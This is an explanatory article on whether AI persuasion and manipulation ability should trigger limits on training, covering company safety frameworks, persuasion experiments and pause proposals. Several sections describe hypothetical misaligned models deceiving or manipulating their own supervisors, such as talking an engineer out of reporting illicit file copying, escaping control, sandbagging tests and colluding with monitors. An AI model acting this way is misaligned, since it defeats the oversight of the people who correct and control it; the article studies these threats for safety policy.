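# Persuasion and manipulation capability as a contested trigger for limits on AI training

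## Persuasion, manipulation and capability triggers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds in conversation. Since 2023, some of the companies that build the most capable models have published safety frameworks, which list abilities that could lead to severe harm and describe what the company will do if a model acquires one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google both list help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. OpenAI also listed persuasion in December 2023, as one of four dangerous abilities, but removed it in April 2025. Five months later Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a narrower ability, harmful manipulation, to its own list. The debate since then has been over whether persuasive ability belongs on such lists, and whether training should stop once a model reaches some level of it.

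### Fair and unfair influence

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. A doctor persuades a patient, for example, by going through the trial results with him until he agrees to take a blood-pressure drug. Some scholars also count threats as persuasion, while others count only reasoned argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between these, counting both fair and unfair means as persuasion as long as the other person could in principle resist.

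Manipulation is unfair persuasion. It exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that damages their ability to decide for themselves. A doctor manipulates her patient if she plays on his fear of dying like his father and rushes him into a decision before he can think. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as when a used-car dealer winds back the odometer. Manipulation doesn't require deception, since the frightened patient may believe nothing false. Coercion is not a form of persuasion. A landlord who threatens to change the locks unless a tenant signs a new lease takes away the tenant's other options without changing her opinion of the lease.

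Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the case of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about his body. Honest argument can also end badly. For example, someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows the child is allergic to it. For this reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate two harms. Manipulation always does some harm as a process, even when it fails, because it bypasses a person's reasoning. It does harm as an outcome only if it succeeds and the person ends up worse off. The choice of term therefore matters for policy. A limit on persuasive ability would also cover a doctor's honest advice, while a limit on manipulation could miss large amounts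 of one-sided but accurate argument.

Among humans, persuasion normally implies an intent to persuade. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop that condition for machines because it is hard to say whether a model intends anything. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want LaMDA to convince him of that.

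### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure how well a model persuades by testing it on people. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follow the usual pattern. Persuadees (the people to be persuaded) first answered three questions about a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged each person's answers. Software then randomly assigned each persuadee to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control conversation in which a chatbot discussed a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, all persuadees answered the three questions again.

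Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that might matter, including stubbornness and prior knowledge, so any later difference between them must come from the conversations or from chance. The control conversation is needed because people often answer a question slightly differently the second time, whatever happened in between, and researchers can use the control group to measure that drift. The percentage-point effect is the persuaded group's average after the conversations minus the control group's average.

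In an invented example, 200 residents of a town rate the statement that the council should close the high street to cars. They are randomly split into two groups of 100, and both groups start with an average rating of 40. A chatbot argues for the closure with the first group and talks about gardening with the second. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the second 42, so the effect is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points. The first group's rise of 12 points would overstate the chatbot's influence, because ratings also rose by 2 points in the gardening group. Real groups rarely start with exactly the same average, so Hackenburg and colleagues use a statistical model that adjusts for each persuadee's first rating and for the issue.

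Many different patterns of movement can produce an average effect of 10 points, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot converted 10 percent of people. If all 100 residents moved by exactly 10 points, only those who began between 40 and 50 changed sides; someone who went from 10 to 20 still opposes the closure. The average would also be 10 if ten residents moved from 0 to 100 and the other ninety didn't move, which makes ten converts. Conversions therefore have to be counted separately. Hackenburg and colleagues did this and found that 48 percent of the initial opponents who talked with an AI ended up as supporters, while the average effect on the scale was about 14 points.

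Votes are even further removed from measured attitudes. A voter chooses between candidates who each stand for many things, perhaps months after any conversation with a chatbot, and most voters will never have had that conversation. Changes in attitude don't reliably predict even simple actions, since earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that a persuader's effects on the two can be unrelated. In a separate experiment, they measured an action directly by having persuadees decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, so a "percentage point" there is one penny per person. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, similarly cautions about Google DeepMind's own studies that what people do in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict what they do outside it.

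The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group had no conversation and instead read information cards that the researchers had picked to favour one side. These studies therefore measure how much more a slanted conversation sways people than slanted reading does. Hackenburg and colleagues compare a persuasive conversation with small talk. The same chatbot would probably score lower against the cards, so effects from the two designs do not belong in one ranking.

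### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In its initial training run, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up most of its knowledge and skill. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves, such as which requests it refuses. Prompting means giving the model written instructions at the time of use, which a company or user can do without changing the model itself. A score in a persuasion experiment depends on both the model and the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, told their AI persuaders to rely on information because earlier research had found that strategy the most effective.

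Prompts also help to separate two properties that people often confuse: capability, which is how well a model can do something when asked, and propensity, which is how often it does it in ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues gave a Google model a hidden goal, such as steering a person towards one side of a policy question. In one condition they instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. They then counted the manipulative tactics in the transcripts and measured how far people's beliefs and choices moved. The number of tactics did not reliably predict the size of the change. A model may therefore manipulate people rarely but very well when asked, or constantly but badly.

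Safety frameworks mostly concern capability, because the people who write them worry about what a determined person could get a model to do. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI therefore planned to test versions of a model that had no safeguards and that it had trained further for a particular misuse.

### From threat to trigger

A trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges those who agreed to it to take a specified action. Turning an ability such as persuasion into a trigger takes four steps, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) illustrates.

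1. Somebody describes a threat. Google looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could bring about severe harm. For persuasion, one such path might be a hostile government that sets chatbots to work on the voters of another country.
2. The developer sets a capability threshold. Google's term is a Critical Capability Level, or CCL, and it means the least a model would have to be able to do for the harm to follow. For manipulation, Google's draft version is roughly the ability to change beliefs and behaviour, systematically and substantially, where the stakes are high.
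3. The developer chooses a test. Testing happens at intervals and models improve in between, so Google also sets an "alert threshold", meant to give warning if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
4. The developer fixes a response. At Google this is a plan that usually consists of safeguards on the model's use and protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

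The first three steps produce only a measurement, and the fourth can be more or less binding. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google allows itself to conclude that the risk is acceptable and the CCL still distant, and to move the threshold. A stricter trigger would not leave that choice. A company can also rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion. An agreement between governments would be harder to rewrite, but the governments would first have to agree on all four steps.

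### Halting training and limiting deployment

The response can apply to training or to deployment. A training halt stops further development of a model, whether or not anyone outside the company has used it. A deployment limit restricts who may use a finished model, for what purposes and with which safeguards.

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would grade each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below. A critical grade for persuasion meant roughly that the model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. Even during a halt in development, OpenAI (2023) allowed work that made the model safer, and the halt would have ended if safeguards brought the grade down to high. Google, by contrast, requires safeguards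 against misuse only before a model goes to outside users. Its developers may keep using and improving the model internally, provided that they judge its weights secure enough.

A deployment limit leaves the capable model on servers, where employees can access it and a thief might copy it. Halting training prevents that but sacrifices more, because training improves many abilities at once and a halt stops progress on all of them. A halt also requires earlier testing. OpenAI planned to run its tests during training as well as after it, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Google does its full assessment before the first release to outsiders, which is early enough for a deployment limit but may be too late for a halt.

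### The positions in dispute

One camp wants persuasion to be a trigger that requires a developer to stop training a model if it becomes a superhuman persuader. People disagree about whether "superhuman" means better than the average person, the best experts or any human at all. OpenAI's 2023 rule came closest to such a trigger, and some observers regretted its loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called persuasion one of the best things about the original list and objected to dropping it.

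A second position leaves persuasion out of frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI has taken this position since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and points to its rules against using its products to manipulate political views. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, includes harmful manipulation as an "exploratory" risk. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle this risk better than testing before release.

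The third position is to track models' ability to manipulate people and limit deployment if a model becomes too good at it, without stopping training. Google DeepMind (2025) adopted this position when it added its manipulation threshold, which it still labels exploratory.

Sceptics doubt that the danger is large enough to need any of these measures. Some of their best points appear in the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, even though its results favour AI. The number of people a message reaches varies far more than how well it persuades each of them, and AI does not obviously overcome the short attention and settled opinions that campaigners have always faced. Participants in those experiments were also paid, and it is much harder to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention for a political argument without payment.

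## The case for making mass persuasion a trigger

Skilled persuasion has always been expensive because someone has to talk with each person, find out what she cares about and answer her objections. People who want to limit persuasive AI fear that models will make this work almost free. They expect cheap persuasion to help fraudsters, spies and political campaigns, and to give a lot of power to whoever controls the best models. They also fear that a model could manipulate its own supervisors. Deployment limits would help against the fraudsters and the campaigns. The better arguments for halting training concern a model's owners and supervisors, because the owners can misuse the model, and the model can manipulate its supervisors, before any outsider has used it.

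Contributors to online forums about AI risk were making versions of this case by 2020 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They worried that AI could change people's minds through long relationships rather than a few clever sentences. Evolution has presumably made people wary of strangers who want something from them, and the evidence that advertising and social media change many minds was mixed. But friends and partners probably change people's views over months of conversation, and an AI companion could offer that sort of contact to millions of people at once. The forum writers also had reason to expect models to learn persuasion early, because people react to messages within minutes or hours, and a developer can collect those reactions in bulk and train a model on them. Planning over months is far harder to practise. A model might therefore become a dangerous persuader before it was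 dangerous in any other way. Even so, some who took this threat seriously thought it was several times smaller than the threat from AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

### Cheap conversation

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts to examine how cheap machine-written text would affect influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to sway an audience. They argued that lower costs would make propaganda worth attempting for more people, and that firms selling it for hire could gain an edge by automating their writing. Propagandists who know little of a country's language and habits could write convincingly for its citizens. Investigators would also lose a useful clue, because they often uncover campaigns by finding the same text posted by many accounts,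 and a model can word every message differently.

Models could also make it affordable to argue with people one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a political campaign pays canvassers £15 an hour and each has three proper conversations an hour. A million conversations would cost £5 million in wages and take about 170 people a year of full-time work. If a chatbot could hold the same conversation for a penny's worth of computing, the million would cost £10,000. The campaign could hold them all in one evening if a million people were willing to talk.

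A chatbot might also persuade better than a person. Burtell and Woodside point out that a model can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. It doesn't get tired or lose patience with difficult people. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him only every few months, whereas a model could check in as often as works best and adjust its approach based on all the other patients it has talked to. Burtell and Woodside also note that chatbots have disadvantages, since they lack body language and first-hand experience of things like the restaurants they review, and many people distrust machines.

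Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but did not claim to know exactly how. They could not predict, for example, which new abilities, such as writing long persuasive arguments, would appear as a side effect of ordinary research. This uncertainty is a reason to test models for persuasion during training, because a company trying to build a better general assistant may unintentionally build a model that is much better at producing propaganda.

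### Fraud and espionage

A model that persuades only as well as an ordinary person could still do harm. OpenAI compared such a model's likely effect on politics, marketing and fraud to that of hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. Fraudsters already send millions of crude emails, but more convincing frauds take time. A man who poses as a widow's new boyfriend has to write to her every day for weeks before he asks for money, so he can deceive only a few widows at once, but with a chatbot he could deceive thousands.

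The same applies to spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person to get a password or other secret, and to the recruitment of spies. Both differ from politics because the persuader can fail nearly every time and still succeed overall. An intelligence service that approaches a thousand officials and wins over one may get everything it wanted, whereas a party that wins over one voter in a thousand has mostly wasted its effort. A small average effect in an experiment would therefore do little to reassure the officials' employer, who has to worry about the most susceptible person on the staff.

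### Elections

Burtell and Woodside imagine a voter who has an AI romantic partner and has just watched a debate between two candidates. The AI asks what he thought of the debate and, as they talk, casts doubt on one candidate's competence. It can pick the doubts that will trouble him, whereas a party's attack advertisement has to suit everyone who sees it. He also trusts the AI more than he would trust an advertisement.

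Proponents are especially concerned about speed. A new political idea normally spreads from person to person, which gives opponents time to reply. If one organisation could talk to millions of voters directly, opinion might shift before parties, newspapers and courts had worked out what was happening. The organisation could also sway voters without arguing with them, because people tend to adopt the views they think others around them hold, and often misjudge what those views are. Large numbers of automated accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular and so win it some real supporters.

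Most of these dangers require many members of the public to talk to the model or read what it writes. In principle, a government or developer could therefore deal with them by limiting deployment, for example by banning political campaigning with the model or keeping it off companion apps. Anyone who wants training to stop has to show that such limits would fail, or that some of the harm would occur without any public release.

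### Concentrated power

Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive AI to favour people with money, personal data and access to AI experts. If companies sell persuasion as a service, buyers may need only money. If governments ban commercial persuaders, that may leave the technology to states and criminals. Burtell and Woodside also consider what would happen if machines became more persuasive than 99 percent of humans and spread without regulation. Machines might then hold most of a society's persuasive power, and the public's beliefs might come to depend on the few people who ran them.

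A deployment limit still leaves a few people with access to the model. Suppose a company decides that its new model is too persuasive for the public and keeps it in-house. Its lobbyists could still use the model to prepare for meetings with the legislators deciding how to regulate the company. A government that wanted to stay in office could demand access. Burtell and Woodside add that a thief can copy a stolen model across the internet, unlike stolen centrifuges or uranium.

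A training halt would prevent all of this, as it would with any dangerous ability. Advocates of a persuasion trigger would add that persuasion is an unusually direct route to political power. A cyberattack can bring down a government's computers, but a ruler who can persuade most of the population can hold power without attacking anything.

### Influence over a model's own supervisors

The remaining danger comes from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, describe how such a model might escape its developer's control by exploiting a flaw in the computer system it runs on or by inducing an engineer to help it. They list deception as a dangerous ability partly because it involves predicting how a lie will affect a person and remembering what to conceal to maintain the lie.

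A misaligned model could do this without reaching the public. Suppose a tired engineer finds signs in a log that a model has been copying files it should not touch. The model might convince her that the log entry comes from a known bug and that reporting it would delay the launch for no good reason. It would need to persuade only her, and she would be talking to it months before any customer did, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late.

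For this reason Shevlane and colleagues doubt that deployment limits are always enough. They argue that even a restricted release of a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose an extreme risk. They also argue that developers should look for the skills a model would need to manipulate its engineers in this way before it has them in full. They don't claim that any model of 2023 could do so.

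### Persuasion on the early risk lists

Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed nine abilities that developers should test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Self-proliferation means getting out of the developer's systems and running copies of itself elsewhere.

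The authors' category of persuasion and manipulation included shaping people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and getting people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical things. They listed political strategy separately, as the social understanding and planning needed to gain influence among many competing actors. A good persuader without political strategy might persuade everyone they talked to but choose the wrong people to talk to. The authors expected the worst scenarios to combine several abilities, and noted that a human user could supply any that the model lacked.

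They were concerned with very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They also counted severe disruption of the social and political order, including war between states, significant erosion of public discourse, and populations or governments losing control over their own affairs. Persuasion could plausibly cause such political harm without killing anyone, which helps explain why it appeared alongside bioweapons.

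Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Developers should test smaller models for early warning signs before a large training run, then test the large model regularly during training. If the results are worrying enough, they should delay or pause the run. They could then investigate the cause, change the data or training method, or settle for a smaller model. Eventually, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve risky runs.

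This is a case for a training trigger, and persuasion is among the abilities that could set it off. But the paper names no score at which a model would be too persuasive. It also leaves aside structural risks, which depend heavily on how a model interacts with society, because tests of the model reveal less about them. This is a problem for a persuasion trigger, because how much a chatbot damages an election depends on the voters, the press and the other side's chatbots as well as its own skill.

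### OpenAI's four grades of persuasion

Seven months later, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models on persuasion and attached consequences to the grades. A model's grade depended on the highest level of human persuasion it could match at almost no cost. Strong human persuasion, such as a polished podcast or a long conversation on a doorstep, is rare and takes a lot of work, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. A model only as persuasive as an average newspaper columnist could therefore matter a great deal. The last column below shows what OpenAI would do with a model that still had the grade after safeguards.

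| Grade | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reason for the grade | What OpenAI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact | Release it and develop it further |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns, ordinary scammers and spear phishers | Release it and develop it further |
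| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat that would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Stop development, except for work on safety |

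OpenAI was willing to tolerate a good deal of harmful persuasion. It would have released a model graded medium for persuasion, even though it accepted that such a model would help scammers and partisan journalists. It would have withheld a model that threatened elections from the public but continued to train it. The company promised to stop training only if a model reached the critical grade.

The step from high to critical is very large. The high level describes a country-wide change agent, presumably somebody like the leader of a successful mass movement, and such people have existed. The critical level requires the ability to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Nobody has ever had that ability, so "superhuman" here means beyond any human, and a model could out-persuade every professional campaigner without reaching it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades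 expert humans, but that would not have been enough to stop training under OpenAI's rule, since about half of the initial opponents in their experiment remained unconvinced.

OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering in the persuasion category. Social engineering means tricking people into handing over information or access, for example by pretending to call from the IT department. A model's persuasion grade could therefore reflect how well it lied to its supervisors as well as how well it argued for a tax cut. OpenAI described its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envisage. That may explain why it included persuasion, which could play a part in many disasters that are not mainly political.

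OpenAI admitted that the study of catastrophic risk from AI was at an early stage and called its thresholds for the medium, high and critical grades speculative. It expected to revise them, and it left the details of the tests to a separate scorecard. For an advocate of the trigger, this was an acceptable start, because a company can correct a rough threshold as evidence comes in but can't go back and run pre-release tests on a model it has already released.

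### When OpenAI would have stopped training

OpenAI graded each category separately, and a critical grade in any one of them invoked the rule. Persuasion alone could therefore have stopped the development of an otherwise harmless model. But the trigger was less strict than it sounds, because the rule used the grade after safeguards.

A model that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything would not necessarily have stayed on hold for long. OpenAI might have trained it to refuse manipulative requests, limited access to a few employees, and tested it again. If its grade had fallen to high, OpenAI could have gone on making it more capable. OpenAI also promised that if it expected a model to become critical, it would have the safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level, rather than waiting until release.

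One condition addressed the danger to a model's own supervisors. If a model had critical abilities before safeguards were in place, OpenAI said it would need dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks at that level of risk unless told to. For persuasion, this would mean evidence that the model was not already manipulating people on its own initiative. Refusals and access lists could not provide this evidence, because the people with access are the ones a misaligned model would try to influence.

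OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designated, would have decided whether to stop training, though the board could reverse the decision. A preparedness team was to run the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group was to make recommendations. OpenAI told the advisory group to prefer the least disruptive measures and to treat a pause as a last resort, though one that might prove necessary. It also planned for independent auditors to check the test results, but no outsider could have forced a halt or prevented OpenAI from removing the persuasion category.

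### Proposals for pauses and red lines

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would pause AI development or ban certain kinds of AI, but many of these agreements would stop training for reasons unrelated to persuasion scores.

Some proposals would limit computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from 2023, would use such a cap to impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes global limits that would fall over time, since better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The campaign group PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty under which an international agency would have to approve large training runs. Developers would have to guarantee a model's safety before training it if they expected it to be more capable than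 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or if it would take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train or have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of AI far beyond human ability, also begin with computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) draws on the institute's research and compares such a treaty to past arms-control agreements.

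A limit on computing power has a large practical advantage, because inspectors can count chips without agreeing on what manipulation is. It would also prevent whatever persuasive ability comes from very large training runs, but it could miss a smaller model trained specifically to persuade. Goldstein and colleagues suggested in 2023 that propagandists might adapt a small model because that would probably be cheaper than building a big one. Someone mainly worried about persuasion would therefore want a test of persuasive ability as well as a limit on computing power.

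Other proposals could include a persuasion test. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing is the closest in form to OpenAI's old rule. As Lawfare describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails must stop working on it. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the problem has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Persuasion would be a trigger if the participants chose to test for it and agreed on a failing score. An American court might, however, treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output that is illegal under competition law.

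*Article IV* of a draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let an international agency monitor approved training runs and pause one run or a whole class of them if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause AI when government safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable, including the risk that humans lose control. Under either treaty, a finding about persuasion could lead to a halt if the agency or the institutes considered it serious enough, but neither treaty requires them to act at any particular level of persuasion.

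In March 2024, scientists and policy experts met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, twenty-four of them, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, and deceive its designers or regulators about any of these. The signatories wanted governments to stop developers from building such systems as well as from releasing them.

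The IDAIS list of red lines does not include persuasion. Its red line on deception would cover a model that misled its testers about its ability to launch cyberattacks, but not one that misled voters about a candidate. Its red line on power seeking forbids AI systems from unduly increasing their own power and influence, so it might not cover a politician who used an obedient chatbot to increase his own power. But the signatories called their list non-exhaustive and said they would add to it at later meetings.

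The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the 2025 United Nations General Assembly, warns of widespread disinformation and "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children", alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. More than 300 prominent people have supported it. They want international rules against the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI but, as eWeek reported, do not demand concrete next steps. They suggest that countries draft red lines, that scientists publish standards for checking them, and that governments eventually negotiate a binding treaty. Their call could lead to bans, but it does not ask for a halt in training when a model becomes too persuasive.

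*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) keeps persuasion on its list of risks but only measures it. In some of its tests, a model tries to change the opinions of human participants, and in others it tries to persuade a second model that plays a voter. A treaty agency could use tests like these, but somebody would still have to decide which result should stop a training run.

Burtell and Woodside considered a more direct measure, a moratorium on AI persuasion. They accepted that a successful one would avoid all the dangers they had described. If governments instead reserved the technology for a few trusted users, they would have to agree on whom to trust, and rival countries probably wouldn't trust each other. A universal, enforced moratorium might avoid that problem. But it would have to define persuasion, and Burtell and Woodside doubted that anyone could do this well,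 because almost anything can persuade. Thailand's government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of the country. They concluded that a ban covering every form of influence would prohibit a large share of AI, while a narrower one would leave many loopholes.

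## The case for leaving persuasion out of catastrophic-risk frameworks

People who would keep persuasion out of these frameworks mostly accept that chatbots can mislead voters and help fraudsters. But they think this harm usually builds up slowly, that tests before release reveal little about it, and that laws, investigations and usage rules address it better than halting training would. OpenAI took much the same view when it left persuasion out of the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025.

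### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on other rules for smaller harms. It tests models for an ability before release, and prepares safeguards against it, if the risk meets five criteria:

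- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm at the end of the chain meets the definition above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same people behind it.
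- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI decided that three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). It put five others into "Research Categories", which it studies because they might qualify later. These include nuclear and radiological capabilities, and sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI did not include persuasion in either group.

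OpenAI also dropped the grades "low" and "medium", because it said they had played no part in its decisions, and kept "high" and "critical". A model that reaches high in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. The revision kept this halt rule, which covers all three tracked categories but no longer applies to persuasion.

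### Which criteria persuasion fails

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. Any judgment about a specific criterion is therefore an interpretation, and it depends on how persuasive the model in question is. A chatbot that argues as well as a professional campaigner is a very different case from one at OpenAI's old critical level, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

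The campaigner-level chatbot is least likely to meet the severity criterion. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election would qualify only if it led to one of these. Shevlane and colleagues had counted serious damage to the political order as an extreme harm in itself, and persuasion looks much more dangerous under their definition. The chatbot would also have to persuade a lot of people to cause many deaths. As a hypothetical example, if refusing a vaccine raised a person's risk of dying by one in a thousand, the chatbot would have to talk two million people out of the vaccine to cause 2,000 deaths. A model at the old critical level could cause that many by persuading far fewer people, for example by talking a general into starting a war.

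OpenAI may have left persuasion out mainly because of severity, since its explanation refers to the framework's "specific definition of severe harms". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the decision differently. The only technical ground he could find for it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

Ordinary persuasion probably fails that requirement. Opinions shift over weeks or months, which gives opponents time to answer and journalists time to investigate, and voters who regret their choice can reverse it at the next election. People who have inhaled a nerve agent have no similar chance to undo the harm. thezvi accepts that a harm society can fix after it has started may not belong in the framework, but he objects that people who have been persuaded may not want to fix anything. If a chatbot convinces most of a country that elections are a waste of money,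 the country may not hold another one in which voters could reconsider. He also points out that a model at the critical level could presumably convince people that it wasn't.

Persuasion is hard to measure in the way OpenAI requires, regardless of how capable the model is. An experiment can show that a conversation shifted people's answers by 10 points on a scale, but OpenAI's framework requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The risk from biological weapons is easier to measure. OpenAI divides the development of such a weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and tests how much a model helps at each. Nobody has a similar list of stages for bringing down a democracy, and much of what happens along the way depends on the press, rival parties and the police.

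The remaining two criteria, novelty and plausibility, are easier to meet. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach at that cost or for those people, so a use of propaganda can qualify even though propaganda is ancient. For example, no dozen extremists in 2021 could have held ten million personal conversations in a week. For plausibility, OpenAI requires only an identifiable path to severe harm, and one is easy to describe. A hostile government could use chatbots to inflame an ethnic conflict until it turns into a massacre, although this would require many people to make terrible decisions.

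So a campaigner-level chatbot fails on severity, measurement and probably reversibility, while a model at the old critical level clearly fails only on measurement. That matters because the thresholds for the tracked categories also describe abilities that no model had in 2025. The critical threshold for self-improvement, for example, includes a superhuman research scientist. If OpenAI had judged persuasion by its most dangerous level too, it would naturally have demoted persuasion to the Research Categories, which exist partly for abilities that no one can yet measure rigorously. To justify removing persuasion altogether, OpenAI also has to show that it can deal with the risk better by other means.

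### What replaced the category

OpenAI now handles persuasion mainly through rules about its products. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for customers who break the rules, including those running influence operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

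The company considers many of the remaining problems too big for one company to solve. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition developing standards for recording where pictures, videos and other content came from. It has also worked with lawmakers and other companies to support bills on the subject in Florida and California.

There is a good argument for monitoring how people use a model instead of testing it beforehand. A hospital's fundraiser and a foreign intelligence officer might both ask a chatbot for a moving message about long waits for surgery. The fundraiser signs hers and sends it to donors, while the officer posts his from 5,000 fake accounts posing as patients. The two messages could be identical, so a test of the model's writing would not distinguish them, but an investigator who noticed the fake accounts would have a strong clue to the deception.

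This works only where OpenAI can see how its models are being used. Its investigators cannot monitor a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's computers. A rule for customers also doesn't restrain the company's own lobbyists. Provenance records may expose a fake video, but they do little about a long text conversation, and an argument can mislead people even if they know a machine wrote it.

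The Model Spec has a different weakness because it only describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five core values, along with honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models are supposed to help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

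Parts of the old persuasion category remain elsewhere in the framework. The research category for long-range autonomy covers models that could carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction, including any social engineering they needed. Another research category, undermining safeguards, includes deception and collusion with the AI systems meant to supervise a model. If a model reaches high or critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. These provisions cover some of the danger that a model will manipulate its own supervisors. But they treat manipulation as one step in an attack, so a model that was extremely persuasive and not otherwise dangerous would not trigger any of them.

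### How the old category worked in practice

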